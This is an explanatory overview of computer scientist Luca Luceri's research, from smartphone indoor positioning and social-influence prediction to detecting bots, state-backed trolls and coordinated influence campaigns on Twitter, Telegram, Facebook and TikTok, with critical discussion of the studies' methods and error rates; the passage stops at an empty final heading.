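# Luca Luceri: career and research on online manipulation

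## From telecommunications engineering to social influence, 2009–2020

Luca Luceri is an Italian computer scientist at the University of Southern California (USC) who studies how people and software manipulate public opinion on social media. According to his Information Sciences Institute staff profile, *Luca Luceri*, he designs algorithms that detect such manipulation and looks for ways to limit it. He originally trained as a telecommunications engineer, and his first paper was about finding one's position inside a building.

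### Basic concepts

Most of Luceri's work treats a social media platform as a network of points, usually accounts, connected by links. A link may mean that one account follows another or that two people went to the same events, and the results depend a good deal on which definition a researcher picks.

Social influence is the effect of other people's behaviour on what a person does or believes. Homophily is the tendency of similar people to be connected. Both produce nearly the same pattern in the data, in which friends do the same things.

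An invented example shows how shared taste can look like influence. Suppose that a town has 1,000 pairs of friends, and that friends share their taste in music but don't influence each other's decision to attend a jazz concert. In 500 pairs both friends like jazz, and each has a 60 per cent chance of going. In the other 500 neither likes jazz, and each has a 10 per cent chance. The first friend goes in about 350 pairs, and the second also goes in about 185 of these, or 53 per cent. In the remaining 650 or so pairs, the second friend goes in about 165, or 25 per cent. A researcher who had data on friendships and attendance, but not taste, would wrongly conclude that a friend's decision to go doubles a person's chance of going. Among the jazz lovers alone, that chance is 60 per cent whether or not the friend goes.

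*Interpretable Stochastic Block Influence Model* (2020), a paper on influence between communities, mentions propensity score matching, one of the methods economists use for this problem. It compares people who were about equally likely to be exposed to a friend's behaviour, some of whom saw it and some of whom did not. Matching helps only to the extent that the data include the traits that make people alike.

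An influence operation is an organised, usually covert campaign to sway public opinion. Some of its accounts may be bots, which are run by software, and others may be trolls, which are run by people who pose as ordinary users for the campaign, often with a state's backing. To find such accounts, researchers often use a trained classifier, a program that learns from examples how to sort new cases. It might learn from accounts that people have labelled as bot or human, and then sort unlabelled accounts. A neural network can serve as a classifier. It passes numbers through layers of simple units and adjusts the strength of the connections between them until its answers fit the examples.

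Luceri's research before 2020 hardly involved large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from text and can write and respond to language. But in his doctoral thesis, *Privacy Leakage and the Manipulation of Public Opinion in Online Social Networks*, Luceri (2020) warned that OpenAI's GPT-2 let people program bots whose short posts look genuine.

### Bari, Milan and Sydney

Luceri studied telecommunications engineering at the Polytechnic University of Bari from 2009 to 2012 and took a master's degree in the same subject at the Polytechnic University of Milan from 2012 to 2014, both with full marks and honours. He researched indoor positioning for his master's thesis at the University of New South Wales in Sydney from March to August 2014.

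Satellite positioning often fails indoors because buildings block the signal. In pedestrian dead reckoning, the phone instead starts from a known point and adds up the walker's steps, each with a length and a heading. Step length is fairly easy to estimate. Heading is harder, because it usually comes from the magnetometer, the phone's compass, and buildings distort the Earth's magnetic field.

In *A collaborative approach to heading estimation for smartphone-based PDR indoor localisation*, Jalal Abadi, Luceri and colleagues (2014) used other walkers' phones to correct for the distortion. Magnetic disturbances tend to cover only a small area, so when several people walk the same way, only some of their compasses are likely to be wrong at a given moment. A trained classifier first discards the headings that seem too far off. The phones then average the rest over wireless links, with no need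 for a central computer. On 92 datasets the average heading error was about 2 degrees, less than a sixth of the error from raw compass readings. The average position error was 55 centimetres, an improvement of 80 per cent, though this assumes a very accurate estimate of the length of each step.

A journal version, *A Cooperative Machine Learning Approach for Pedestrian Navigation in Indoor IoT* (Jalal Abadi, Luceri and colleagues, 2019), followed five years later. It added a step that uses WiFi signal strength to identify which people are walking in the same direction, and this step was right 90 per cent of the time. For the larger groups in the experiments, the researchers had three people walk each corridor up to six times and combined the recordings to simulate as many as 18 walkers.

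### From movement to social ties

In June 2015 Luceri began a doctorate in computer science at the University of Bern and a research post at the University of Applied Sciences and Arts of Southern Switzerland (SUPSI) in Manno. *Infer Mobility Patterns and Social Dynamics for Modelling Human Behaviour* (Luceri, 2016), a two-page outline of his planned research, still focused on telecommunications. He wanted to forecast where people would be and what content they would request, so that a 5G mobile network could adjust in advance. He planned to forecast at two levels, the single user and the crowd, and to use the crowd level where data on a user were missing.

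The part he had already built predicted a person's next stop, using satellite positioning data from 185 phone users. Luceri removed the points at which someone was moving faster than 1.3 metres per second, roughly walking pace, and grouped nearby points into places. A small neural network learned from the first 65 per cent of each person's sequence of places and predicted the rest with an average accuracy of 80.2 per cent. He had not yet run other methods on the same data, so it is hard to say how good that was.

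This predictor used only a person's own past. The outline also proposed using social ties, since someone might go to a place because a friend is there. That idea became the main focus of the doctorate.

### Three kinds of community

To test the idea, Luceri needed records of what people did offline and whom they knew. Both were available on Plancast, a website where users announced events, said whether they would attend, and subscribed to each other's calendars. In *On the Social Influence in Human Behavior*, Luceri, Vancheri and colleagues (2018) used the American part of a dataset of 93,041 users and 401,634 events, excluding users who had attended fewer than 20 events and events with fewer than 20 participants.

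Earlier work mostly looked at a person's direct contacts. Luceri and his co-authors asked whether wider groups matter too, and built three networks over the same users:

- In the social network, a link meant that one user subscribed to another.
- In the physical network, the link between two users was stronger the closer together they lived their social lives. Plancast gave no home addresses, so each user's position was the average location of the events attended, without the outliers.
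- In the homophily network, the strength of a link was the number of events both users had attended, divided by the number that at least one of them had attended. If one person went to 20 events and another to 30, and 10 of these were the same, the strength is 10/40, or 0.25.

A standard algorithm then split each network into communities, groups with many or strong links among their members and few or weak links to the rest of the network. Every user belonged to a social, a physical and a homophily community, and had a circle of direct contacts. For each event, the researchers calculated the share of each of the four groups that attended. A classifier used the four shares to predict whether the user went. Half the test cases were events the user had attended and half were nearby events the user had not, so random guessing would score 50 per cent.

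The classifier was right 81 per cent of the time with all four shares, 77 per cent with direct contacts alone, and 76 or 77 per cent with any one of the communities. When the researchers used only the most informative group for each user, accuracy was 80 per cent, and each of the four groups was the most informative for about a quarter of the users. Adding the communities to direct contacts therefore improved accuracy, but only by four points.

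The study is better evidence that groups predict attendance than that they cause it. The homophily community consists of people who went to the same events, but influence would also lead people to attend the same events. In the concert example, the jazz lovers would end up in one community whether they came because they liked jazz or because others persuaded them. The researchers also seem to have formed the communities from users' full attendance records before setting events aside for testing. If so, the groups were partly based on the same attendance they were then used to predict.

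Luceri and colleagues also sorted users by how strongly their attendance was associated with that of each community. When they plotted these values in three dimensions, the users fell along five distinct lines, which they called fingers. Combining the fingers with low, medium and high levels of influence gave 15 classes. A classifier trained only on other members of a user's class was right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent when trained on all classes together. The researchers concluded that anyone who knows a person's class can predict that person's behaviour without their history. But the researchers had used that history to determine the class, so the privacy gain is smaller than their conclusion suggests.

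### Friends who influence each other

The second influence study turned to a weakness in existing models. These give each friend a separate probability of influencing a person and combine them as if the friends acted independently:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

In *Social Influence (Deep) Learning for Human Behavior Prediction*, Luceri, Braun and Giordano (2018) argued that two friends of a person should have a stronger joint effect on that person if they also influence each other. Older models ignored this connection. If one friend has a 0.4 probability of influencing the person and the other has a 0.5 probability, these models put the chance that at least one succeeds at 1 − 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.7, whether the two are strangers or close friends. Luceri and his colleagues also criticized the older models for learning only from what a person did. If three friends buy a product and the person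 does not, that is also information about who influences the person.

They addressed this with a neural network that took two lists as input, each with one entry per user. The first list had a single 1, marking the person whose attendance was being predicted. The second had a 1 for each of that person's friends who attended the event. The network then predicted whether the person attended. They trained it on equal numbers of events attended and not attended, without specifying how the friends' influence combines.

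On Plancast data, the network was right 85 per cent of the time, compared with 77 or 78 per cent for the five older models. One threshold model identified as many actual attendances as the network, 75 per cent, but it wrongly predicted attendance in 15 per cent of the cases where the person stayed away, against 5 per cent for the network. The cascade model also made this error in 5 per cent of cases, but it identified only 60 per cent of actual attendances.

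Luceri, Braun and Giordano (2019), in *Analyzing and inferring human real-life behavior through online social networks*, extended the test to Foursquare, an app on which people record the places they visit. They also made the test harder by counting only events and places to which at least one friend had gone. A single network for all users was slow to train and needed retraining whenever somebody joined, so they also tried smaller networks, one per user or one per community.

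| Model | Foursquare, New York | Foursquare, Los Angeles | Plancast |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neural network for all users | 89.3% | 87.0% | 85.1% |
| One per community, plus outside friends | 88.1% | 85.3% | 83.7% |
| One per user, direct friends only | 80.1% | 78.0% | 81.2% |
| Older threshold model | 62.3% | 62.0% | 77.8% |
| Older cascade model | 63.2% | 62.9% | 76.9% |

The community version performs almost as well as the full-network version, which is consistent with the earlier finding that data on people beyond a user's direct contacts is informative. The improvement over the older models is large on Foursquare and moderate on Plancast.

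None of these models separates influence from homophily. For events, Luceri and colleagues counted joint attendance as influence in both directions because both people act at the same time. They left the similarity between users to future work. Luceri returned to this problem at USC. The Information Sciences Institute's *Why your friends may be more susceptible to influence than you are* describes a Twitter study that distinguished posts people shared after seeing them from others in their network from posts they shared without such exposure. This shows who shared a post first, but two people with the same tastes may still share it for their own reasons.

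The distinction matters less for privacy, because a prediction can expose someone regardless of why it works. The 2019 paper therefore also tested what happens when friends hide part of their activity. With each friend's action visible only half the time, the network still classified about 70 per cent of a user's activities correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

### Other people's locations

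In *Infringement of Tweets Geo-Location Privacy*, Luceri, Andreoletti and Giordano (2019) applied the same question to location data on Twitter. They asked whether a tweet that carried no location could be placed using the locations on other users' tweets, without using the text. Those users did not have to be friends of the person who posted the tweet. The data covered about 2.2 million tweets by 6,082 users from within 100 kilometres of New York City over 31 days.

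The neural network received snapshots, each covering three hours, that gave every user's last known position and how long ago it was recorded. It then estimated latitude and longitude. The researchers varied the share of tweets with a visible location. At 1 per cent, the network placed 13 per cent of the hidden tweets to within a kilometre, with an average error of 17 kilometres. At 10 per cent, it placed 45 per cent to within a kilometre, with an average error of about 5 kilometres. Accuracy hardly improved beyond 30 per cent. Luceri and colleagues called 10 per cent a critical mass, past which everyone else's privacy is seriously at risk.

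However, they reported that fewer than 1 per cent of tweets carried an explicit location, so Twitter as a whole was well below that level. Some of the accuracy may also come from a person's own earlier positions, which the snapshots appear to include. The risk was greater for people whose contacts shared their locations freely than for the average user.

### The thesis

The University of Bern accepted the thesis on 31 March 2020. Its supervisors were Torsten Braun, professor at Bern, and Silvia Giordano, professor at SUPSI, who had co-written most of the studies above. The thesis covers two dangers of online social networks, leaks of private information and the manipulation of opinion. Luceri links them through social influence, because someone who knows how people affect one another can both predict what a person will do and choose whom to target.

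His main example is Cambridge Analytica, the firm that used Facebook data to aim political advertisements at American voters. About 270,000 people let an app collect their data, and the firm obtained data on some 87 million people by including their friends. The thesis also describes a mobile app meant to warn users of such risks while they are online.

The chapter on manipulation, which covers bots and trolls, originated in Luceri's stay at USC's Information Sciences Institute (ISI) from September 2018 to May 2019. There he began working with the computer scientist Emilio Ferrara.

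## Bots, trolls and the first work with Emilio Ferrara, 2019–2022

Emilio Ferrara is a professor of computer science and communication at USC and leads a research team at its Information Sciences Institute. He is interested in using AI to model and predict human behaviour, according to his institute staff profile, *Emilio Ferrara*. He joined USC's computer science department in 2015. Federal investigations into Russian interference cited his analysis of bots in the 2016 presidential election, according to USC Annenberg's *Emilio Ferrara fuses communications with computer science to track down social media manipulators*. He had co-written papers on Botometer, the bot detector he and Luceri used in their first studies together.

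Luceri arrived at ISI two months before the US midterm elections of November 2018, and the group began collecting tweets about them in early October. The first two joint papers came out in February 2019, more than a year before Luceri finished his doctorate. He then worked as a research scientist at SUPSI from 2020 to 2022, according to *Advancing AI and Computational Social Science for Social Impact* (2024), a profile by ISSNAF, a foundation for Italian scholars in North America. He kept publishing with Ferrara during those years.

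### Liberal and conservative bots

In *Red Bots Do It Better*, Luceri, Deb and colleagues (2019) asked whether bots took sides in the midterms and which side's bots got more response from people. They used nearly 2.6 million tweets from almost a million accounts.

Botometer is a classifier that scores Twitter accounts using about 1,200 features, including their profile, friends, language and timing. A low score means the account is probably human. The researchers counted every account scoring above 0.3 as a bot. By this measure, 21.1 per cent of the accounts were bots, and they had posted 30.6 per cent of the tweets.

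The researchers inferred each account's political side by starting with 38,920 accounts that had linked to more liberal than conservative news outlets, or the reverse. They then spread these labels through the retweet network, so that an account took on the leaning of the accounts around it. When they hid some of the known labels as a test, about 89 per cent of the labels the method assigned were right. They reported that the two sides rarely retweeted each other, but this is partly a product of the method, which used retweets to assign accounts to sides.

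The table compares the two groups of bots. Its figures for human retweets and replies cover only people on the same side as the bots, and the third row is calculated from the paper's tweet counts.

| | Liberal bots | Conservative bots |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 82,118 | 49,488 |
| Tweets per account | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| Bots' share of their side's tweets | 23% | 43% |
| Share of human retweets that were of bots | 14.1% | 25.6% |
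| Share of human replies that were to bots | 4.5% | 15.5% |
| Share of bots' tweets that a human retweeted | 35.3% | 35.0% |

Luceri and his co-authors concluded that conservative bots were better at influencing people. For retweets, the simpler explanation is that these bots posted more. Both groups of bots received human retweets roughly in proportion to how much they tweeted, and a tweet from either group was equally likely to be retweeted by at least one human. The difference in replies is harder to explain by volume, because conservative bots received nearly twice as many even after adjusting for how much each group posted.

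A retweet does not show that a bot changed anyone's mind either, since people also retweet what they already believe. In the abstract of the published version, the researchers ask how effective the bots were "in engaging humans", which fits the evidence better. They left open whether the conservative bots succeeded because of their strategy or because people failed to recognise them.

Conservative bots mostly used the same hashtags as conservative people, and 43 per cent of their retweets were of other conservative bots. Liberal bots used more hashtags that were uncommon among liberal people, some of them provocative, such as #ImpeachTrump. Only 22 per cent of their retweets were of other liberal bots, and 71 per cent were of liberal people.

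### From 2016 to 2018

In the next paper, *Evolution of bot and human behavior during elections*, Luceri, Deb and colleagues (2019) compared the 2016 and 2018 elections by following almost 245,000 accounts that had discussed both. They classified about 31,000 of the accounts, or 12.6 per cent, as bots.

One sign of automation is the time between posts, because software can post around the clock or at short, regular intervals. *Bots, elections, and social media* (2019), an overview of this research, reports that by 2018 statistical tests could not distinguish bots from humans by the timing of their posts. The opinions bots expressed about candidates had also moved closer to those of human users. Luceri and colleagues concluded that bots had changed their behaviour to avoid detection.

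The data show the change but not the reason for it. The sample also leaves out any bot that Twitter had removed before the 2018 election, so the remaining accounts may have been more convincing from the start.

At SUPSI, Luceri continued this work without Ferrara. In *Down the bot hole* (2021), he, Felipe Cardoso and Silvia Giordano examined the year before the midterms and reported that very active bots were central to spreading conspiracy theories.

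### How far to trust the bot counts

All of these results depend on the accuracy of the bot detector. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 accounts are bots, and that a detector catches 80 per cent of the bots but also flags 10 per cent of the people. It flags 40 bots and 95 people, so the researcher reports 13.5 per cent bots instead of 5 per cent, and most of the supposed bots are human. This error affects any later figure based on the same labels. For example, a count of how often people retweet bots will largely consist of people retweeting other people.

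Botometer misclassifies some humans as bots and some bots as humans. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, collected its scores over three months for 4,134 accounts that they already knew to be bots or humans. The scores were imprecise, especially for accounts in German, and varied over time, so Botometer misclassified some accounts even with a strict threshold.

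In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) inspected hundreds of accounts that peer-reviewed studies had counted as bots. They found none that they considered a social bot, meaning an automated account that malicious actors use to manipulate opinion, and concluded that research based on Botometer had only studied the tool's mistakes. That is a strong conclusion to draw from inspection, since a good enough bot would also look human to an inspector. But those who report bots need to show that the accounts are automated, and a Botometer score alone is not enough to show this.

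In the midterm paper, Luceri and his co-authors defended only their choice of threshold. Botometer's developers had rescaled the scores, so 0.3 in the new version was about as sensitive as 0.5 in the old one. Matching the old threshold makes the study comparable with earlier ones, but it doesn't show how many of the flagged accounts were really bots. Yang, Ferrara and Menczer later argued in *Botometer 101* (2022), a guide to the tool for social scientists, that bots were too common for researchers to ignore. The guide came out about six months before Gallwitz and Kreil's paper, so it was not a response to that paper.

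### Inferring what trolls want

The US Congress had published a list of 2,752 Twitter accounts that it had linked to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran trolls during the 2016 US election. Luceri, Giordano and Ferrara (2020) used this list in *Detecting Troll Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to test whether trolls could be identified by their behaviour alone. They kept only accounts that had posted at least 10 times and received at least 10 retweets, replies or mentions, which left 342 trolls and 1,981 organic users.

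They first tried an existing method that groups accounts by their sequences of actions. In four of the five groups it produced, 14 to 17 per cent of the accounts were trolls, close to the share in the whole sample, so the groups were of little use for finding trolls. In the fifth group, whose accounts replied unusually often, only 5 per cent were trolls.

The researchers then added the responses that each account received. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning runs the other way. It takes recorded behaviour and estimates the rewards that would explain it. On Twitter, the researchers defined the terms as follows:

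- The state is the latest response from others. They retweeted the account, replied to or mentioned it, or did nothing.
- The action is what the account does next. It posts a new tweet, retweets someone, replies to or mentions someone, or stays silent.
- The reward is a number for each combination of state and action. A high number means that the account seems strongly motivated to take that action in that state.

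Three states and four actions make 12 combinations. The method estimates a weight for each state and each action, with "no response" and "silent" fixed at zero, and adds them up:

reward = weight of the state + weight of the action

In an invented example, other users retweet an account's post, and the account then posts a new tweet. Nobody responds, and it retweets someone else. Then somebody replies to it, and it stays silent. This gives three pairs: (retweeted, tweet), (no response, retweet) and (replied to, silent). After hundreds of similar steps, the method might give tweeting a weight of 0.9, retweeting 0.4, replying −0.3, being retweeted 0.1 and being replied to 0. The reward for tweeting after being retweeted is then 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0, and the reward for answering a reply is 0 − 0.3 = −0.3. Whoever runs the account appears to want to spread posts and avoid conversation.

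The researchers estimated the 12 rewards for each account and trained a classifier on them to tell trolls from organic users. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen troll as more troll-like than a randomly chosen organic user, was 89.1 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It correctly identified 79.5 per cent of the trolls and 83.2 per cent of the organic users.

Luceri and colleagues called this a conservative model that mainly avoids false accusations, but it would wrongly flag about 168 of every 1,000 organic users. On a platform where trolls are rare, nearly all the flagged accounts would belong to organic users.

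On average, trolls had higher rewards for posting new tweets whatever the response, while organic users seemed to care more about being retweeted. The first finding is partly built into the model, which adds the weights together and so gives tweeting the same bonus in every state. The model therefore cannot represent an account that wants to tweet only after a success.

The researchers acknowledged that they had tested only one campaign, and that trolls could escape detection by acting more like ordinary users. They argued that this might also make the trolls less effective.

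### From rewards to sequences

*Exposing Influence Campaigns in the Age of LLMs* (Ezzeddine, Ayoub and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up at SUPSI and ISI, used the sequence of states and actions directly instead of the rewards. It studied the same 342 trolls and 1,981 organic users. Fatima Ezzeddine wrote the software, and Luceri designed and supervised the study. The first version, from October 2022, was titled *How "troll" are you?*. The journal version added the reference to LLMs in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT.

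The researchers trained an LSTM, a neural network suited to sequences, to label stretches of 200 consecutive state-action pairs as troll or organic. They then slid a 200-pair window along each account's history, one pair at a time. An account's Troll Score is the share of its windows that the network labelled as troll. For example, a history of 300 pairs contains 101 windows. If the network labels 81 of them as troll, the score is about 0.8.

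The AUC was about 99 per cent for single stretches and about 91 per cent for whole accounts. The first figure may be too high, because the researchers appear to have divided stretches rather than accounts between training and testing, so the network could have been trained on other parts of the same account's history. When they removed the responses and kept only the actions, the AUC for stretches fell to about 82 per cent and the network missed almost every troll stretch.

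When classifying whole accounts, the new method was 90.6 per cent accurate, compared with 83.0 per cent for the 2020 method. Two methods that used the text of the tweets did better, at 97.7 and 98.9 per cent. Ezzeddine and colleagues suggested that these methods detect mistakes typical of Russian speakers writing in English, and that an LLM could correct those mistakes.

They also tested their method on the 2020 US election, using 145 accounts from influence operations that Twitter had exposed, mostly linked to Iran, Cuba and Uganda, and 400 organic users. The results were weaker, with accuracy of 79.5 per cent, against 75.6 for the 2020 method and more than 91 for both text methods. The paper gives the new method's AUC as 80.1 per cent in one place and 81.8 in another, and the older method's as 81.8, so the new method did not improve on that measure. Text therefore still worked better than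 behaviour, even for campaigns from other countries. The case for using behaviour instead depends on the prediction that LLMs will make text less revealing, and neither test included accounts known to use them.

### A test on Reddit

Other researchers, in Lausanne and Sydney, have since applied the approach to Reddit. *Beyond Content* (Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu, 2026) cites both troll studies as close earlier work and uses data from 2015 to 2018 on 99 accounts linked to the Internet Research Agency and nearly 12,000 organic users.

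They described each account by its policy, meaning how likely it is to take each action in each state. They estimated the policies in three ways and compared the results with a text-based method. They measured performance with macro-F1, which accounts for both missed trolls and false alarms and weights the two classes equally. These scores are not comparable with the AUC figures above.

| Method | Macro-F1, full history | Macro-F1, first three actions |
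|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | 94.9% | 88.9% |
| Simple counts of actions in each state | 93.9% | 91.4% |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | 93.4% | 88.9% |
| Text | 91.2% | 74.2% |

Here behaviour was a better clue than text, the reverse of the result on Twitter, and its advantage was greatest when the researchers had seen only a few actions. But inverse reinforcement learning did no better than counting. In the 2020 study, Luceri and his co-authors had not compared their rewards with simple counts of the same pairs of actions and responses. The useful part of that study may therefore have been recording actions together with responses, rather than inferring hidden rewards.

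Like the Twitter trolls, most of the Reddit trolls started threads or commented on posts, and few replied to other people's comments. The classifiers consistently missed three accounts that mostly replied to comments. Schneider and colleagues found no clear sign of state sponsorship in what these accounts wrote. They suggested that Reddit had either listed the accounts by mistake or identified them from data that outsiders can't see, such as IP addresses.

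## At USC: detecting coordinated campaigns, 2022–2026

Luceri joined USC's Information Sciences Institute as a postdoctoral fellow in 2022 and became a research scientist there in 2023. For at least part of the fellowship, he also held a research post at SUPSI in Switzerland, according to an author biography at Tech Policy Press, a technology policy website. By late 2024 he was a research assistant professor of computer science at USC and lead scientist at the institute, according to ISSNAF.

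He is also co-principal investigator of two projects described in his Information Sciences Institute profile. INCAS, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA, develops tools to detect and track geopolitical influence campaigns. CARISMA, funded by the Swiss National Science Foundation, builds models to help policymakers choose rules that reduce online harms. Silvia Giordano leads CARISMA from SUPSI. The four-year project began in January 2023, according to SUPSI's *ISIN capofila del progetto CARISMA per regolamentare i social media*.

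In 2024 Luceri won the Embassy of Italy Award, a prize for Italian researchers in the United States who work on artificial intelligence. The jury cited his tools for detecting malicious activity on social media, according to ISSNAF's *Congratulations to Luca Luceri* (2024).

### From single accounts to groups

The bot and troll detectors in Luceri's earlier work classified accounts one at a time. A careful operator can make a single account look ordinary, but it is harder to hide that 50 accounts keep retweeting the same obscure posts. Looking for such groups also doesn't require knowing whether software or a person runs each account.

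Other researchers had looked for groups in this way, but they seldom knew which accounts belonged to a campaign, so they could not measure their errors. *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (Luceri, Pantè and colleagues, 2023) used accounts that Twitter had suspended for taking part in influence operations and whose tweets it had then published. The sample included 9,663 of these accounts, from operations linked to China, Cuba, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, Iran, Russia and Venezuela. It also included, for comparison, 158,822 organic users who had discussed the same topics at the same time.

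The researchers measured five kinds of shared behaviour:

- retweeting the same tweets
- posting the same links
- using the same hashtags in the same order
- retweeting the same users very soon after they post
- posting text with nearly the same meaning

The researchers built a separate similarity network for each behaviour. For retweets, they listed the tweets each account had retweeted and gave rare tweets more weight than popular ones, because thousands of unconnected accounts may retweet a famous politician. They then compared every pair of lists by cosine similarity, which is 0 if two accounts share no retweets and 1 if their weighted lists match. For text, they used a language model to turn each tweet into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and compared those lists instead.

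Here is an invented example with 1,000 accounts. Account A retweets posts 1, 2 and 3, and account B retweets posts 1, 2 and 4. Only 10 accounts retweeted post 1, and another 10 post 2, while posts 3 and 4 drew 100 accounts each. A simple weight is the logarithm of 1,000 divided by the number of accounts that retweeted the post. That gives 2 for the rare posts and 1 for the popular ones:

A = (2, 2, 1, 0)

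B = (2, 2, 0, 1)

To get the similarity, multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up the results, and divide by the lengths of the lists. Each length is the square root of the sum of the squares, here √9 = 3:

similarity = (4 + 4 + 0 + 0) / (3 × 3) = 8/9, or about 0.89

If posts 1 and 2 had been popular and posts 3 and 4 rare, the similarity would be only 2/6, or 0.33. The accounts would still have two posts in common, but retweeting the same popular posts is weak evidence of coordination.

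### Picking out the suspicious accounts

Earlier methods kept only the strongest links in such a network and flagged every account that still had one as suspicious. Luceri and his co-authors instead measured how central each account was, using eigenvector centrality, which is high for accounts linked to many others that are themselves well connected. An account that moderately resembles 50 others, all of which resemble each other, is more suspicious than one that closely resembles a single other account, since those two may just be like-minded friends.

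With thresholds from earlier research, the strongest-link method had an average AUC of between 47 and 61 per cent, depending on the behaviour, where guessing gives 50. Tuning the thresholds raised this to between 52 and 72 per cent. Centrality did better. It also improved precision (the share of flagged accounts that belong to a campaign) by an average of 42 percentage points.

The researchers also combined the five networks into one, linking two accounts if any of the five linked them. The table gives the AUC of the centrality method for each network. The averages in the last row are calculated from the rows above.

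| Operations linked to | Retweets | Links | Hashtags | Fast retweets | Text | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 76% | 84% | 53% | 51% | 62% | 82% |
| Cuba | 96% | 84% | 89% | 72% | 95% | 97% |
| Egypt and UAE | 79% | 80% | 84% | 52% | 78% | 70% |
| Iran | 77% | 66% | 58% | 54% | 77% | 77% |
| Russia | 72% | 89% | 75% | 62% | 78% | 89% |
| Venezuela | 89% | 90% | 64% | 74% | 87% | 88% |
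| Average | 82% | 82% | 71% | 61% | 80% | 84% |

Luceri and colleagues recommend the combined network because no single behaviour worked for every country. By this measure, however, shared links or shared retweets alone did almost as well on average, and for Egypt and the UAE the combined network did worse than four of the five separate ones. The combined network had better coverage, with between 84 and 97 per cent of each country's campaign accounts, whereas the network of shared links contained 94 per cent of the Russian accounts but only 44 per cent of the Cuban ones.

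They also trained a classifier on each account's position in the combined network, for cases where some campaign accounts are already known. When accounts from all the countries were mixed together, it found 70 per cent of the campaign accounts, and 95 per cent of the accounts it flagged belonged to campaigns.

The comparison may overstate how well all of these methods work. The data included about 5,100 tweets per campaign account but only about 80 per organic user, and an account with more tweets has more chances to overlap with others. The researchers also warned that the organic users might form separate networks for reasons unrelated to being genuine.

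### Fans, activists and false positives

The method assumes that genuine users act independently. Fans of a singer who agree to post the same hashtags at the same hour, or activists who all share one petition, would also form a dense group in a similarity network. This is not coordinated inauthentic behaviour, because they make no secret of acting together. Vargas, Emami and Traynor had found in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020) that legitimate community activity made their classifier less accurate.

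As with the bot and troll detectors, false alarms matter more when campaign accounts are rare. About 6 per cent of the accounts in the 2023 study belonged to campaigns. If only one in 1,000 did, a classifier with the same error rates would wrongly flag about three organic users for every campaign account it caught.

Luceri and his co-authors wrote that their model should be one tool among several. In later studies, Luceri and his colleagues set strict thresholds, then inspected the accounts by hand. A strict threshold reduces chance matches but doesn't rule out activists, who may be more alike than members of a covert campaign. An investigator needs separate evidence of deceit to distinguish the two groups.

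### The 2024 US election

Ferrara and Luceri led the Election Integrity Initiative, a project on the 2024 US presidential election. As part of the project, Minici, Cinus and colleagues (2024) collected 17.8 million tweets by 2.7 million users of X, formerly Twitter, from May to July for *Uncovering coordinated cross-platform information operations*. They built a network of accounts that had shared the same links in May and kept only the most central, which left 34. They then found six more accounts that behaved very similarly in June and July.

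In this case, there was separate evidence of deceit. Fifteen of the 34 accounts had the same sentence in their profiles, including the misspelling "clik". The group promoted six mock news sites, four of which had identical content, and a YouTube channel whose logo appeared on the copied sites. The material favoured Donald Trump, and four accounts posted AI-generated images. The method had found the accounts without using the politics or the quality of the links. By 25 October, X had suspended eight of the 34 and restricted two.

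Luceri said the main danger was an illusion of public consensus that might affect how people vote (Lee, 2024, *Researchers uncover an information operation threatening the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election*). The study did not measure any effect on voting. Minici and colleagues reported that tweets linking to the mock sites averaged 5,600 a day at first and later about 1,000, and concluded that the campaign had gained significant momentum. But only just over 500 accounts had shared the sites by 1 July, or about one in 5,000 of the users in the data. A few very active accounts could have produced most of the tweets.

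The sequel, *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (2024), by Cinus, Luceri, Minici and Ferrara, added Telegram and Facebook. The researchers used links to connect accounts on different platforms, since a web address is the same everywhere. They raised the thresholds for similarity and centrality together until only dense groups remained, in which most of the possible connections between accounts exist.

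Coordinated accounts made up about 1 per cent of the Telegram channels but posted nearly half of all links to Russian state-affiliated media, in more than 2,000 messages. None of these accounts had a known tie to a media organisation. The researchers called this evidence of potential foreign interference. The pattern is a reason to investigate, but people can also share Russian media because they agree with it.

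Some of the other groups look more like false positives. A separate search for similar text found 16 coordinated Facebook accounts, all belonging to The Young Turks, a left-leaning American media network. On X, a group of 19 accounts mostly shared links to Fox News, and many of their profiles mentioned religious and conservative principles. Fans of the channel could easily fit that description. The Young Turks' existing audience also affects the engagement results. A typical post by a coordinated Facebook account received 317 likes, comments and shares, compared with 89 for other accounts, but 16 of the 25 coordinated accounts belonged to the network.

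### TikTok

TikTok was harder to study because it has few reposts and most of its content is video. In *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2026), Luceri, Salkar and colleagues analysed 1.35 million election videos by 362,000 users from August to October 2024. They compared users on seven behaviours, including hashtag order, posting time, linked websites, speech and images.

An earlier version by Luceri, Salkar and colleagues (2025) describes the groups in detail, using 793,000 of the videos, from August and September. In August, 68 accounts used identical sequences of hashtags. Their usernames all began with the same presidential candidate's name, which the researchers withheld. The accounts posted one after another, less than five minutes apart, and their videos had the same watermark. More than a third of the videos had AI-generated voices. The accounts were open about whom they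 supported but seem to have hidden that one person or team was running them.

A second group promoted a film about another candidate. The group had 16 accounts in August and 33 in September, all linking to a page that asked for visitors' names and email addresses. Other groups had little to do with the election. They sold merchandise for both parties, copied videos about the stock market, or used election keywords in posts asking for donations for families in Gaza.

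For several behaviours, the researchers found only ordinary users. Users who often replied to comments with videos were strongly partisan, but they did not post at the same times or repeat each other's content, so the researchers judged them organic. In the earlier version, similar speech did little to reveal coordination, because thousands of people reuse the same clips of rallies and news. In the final version, the researchers looked for the most synchronised cases and reported that many coordinated accounts shared identical voice tracks.

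TikTok had removed only a small fraction of the accounts the researchers identified. Unlike the 2023 study, this one had no list of confirmed campaign accounts, so nobody knows how many campaigns the method missed or how many flagged accounts belonged to genuine users.

### Operators who adapt

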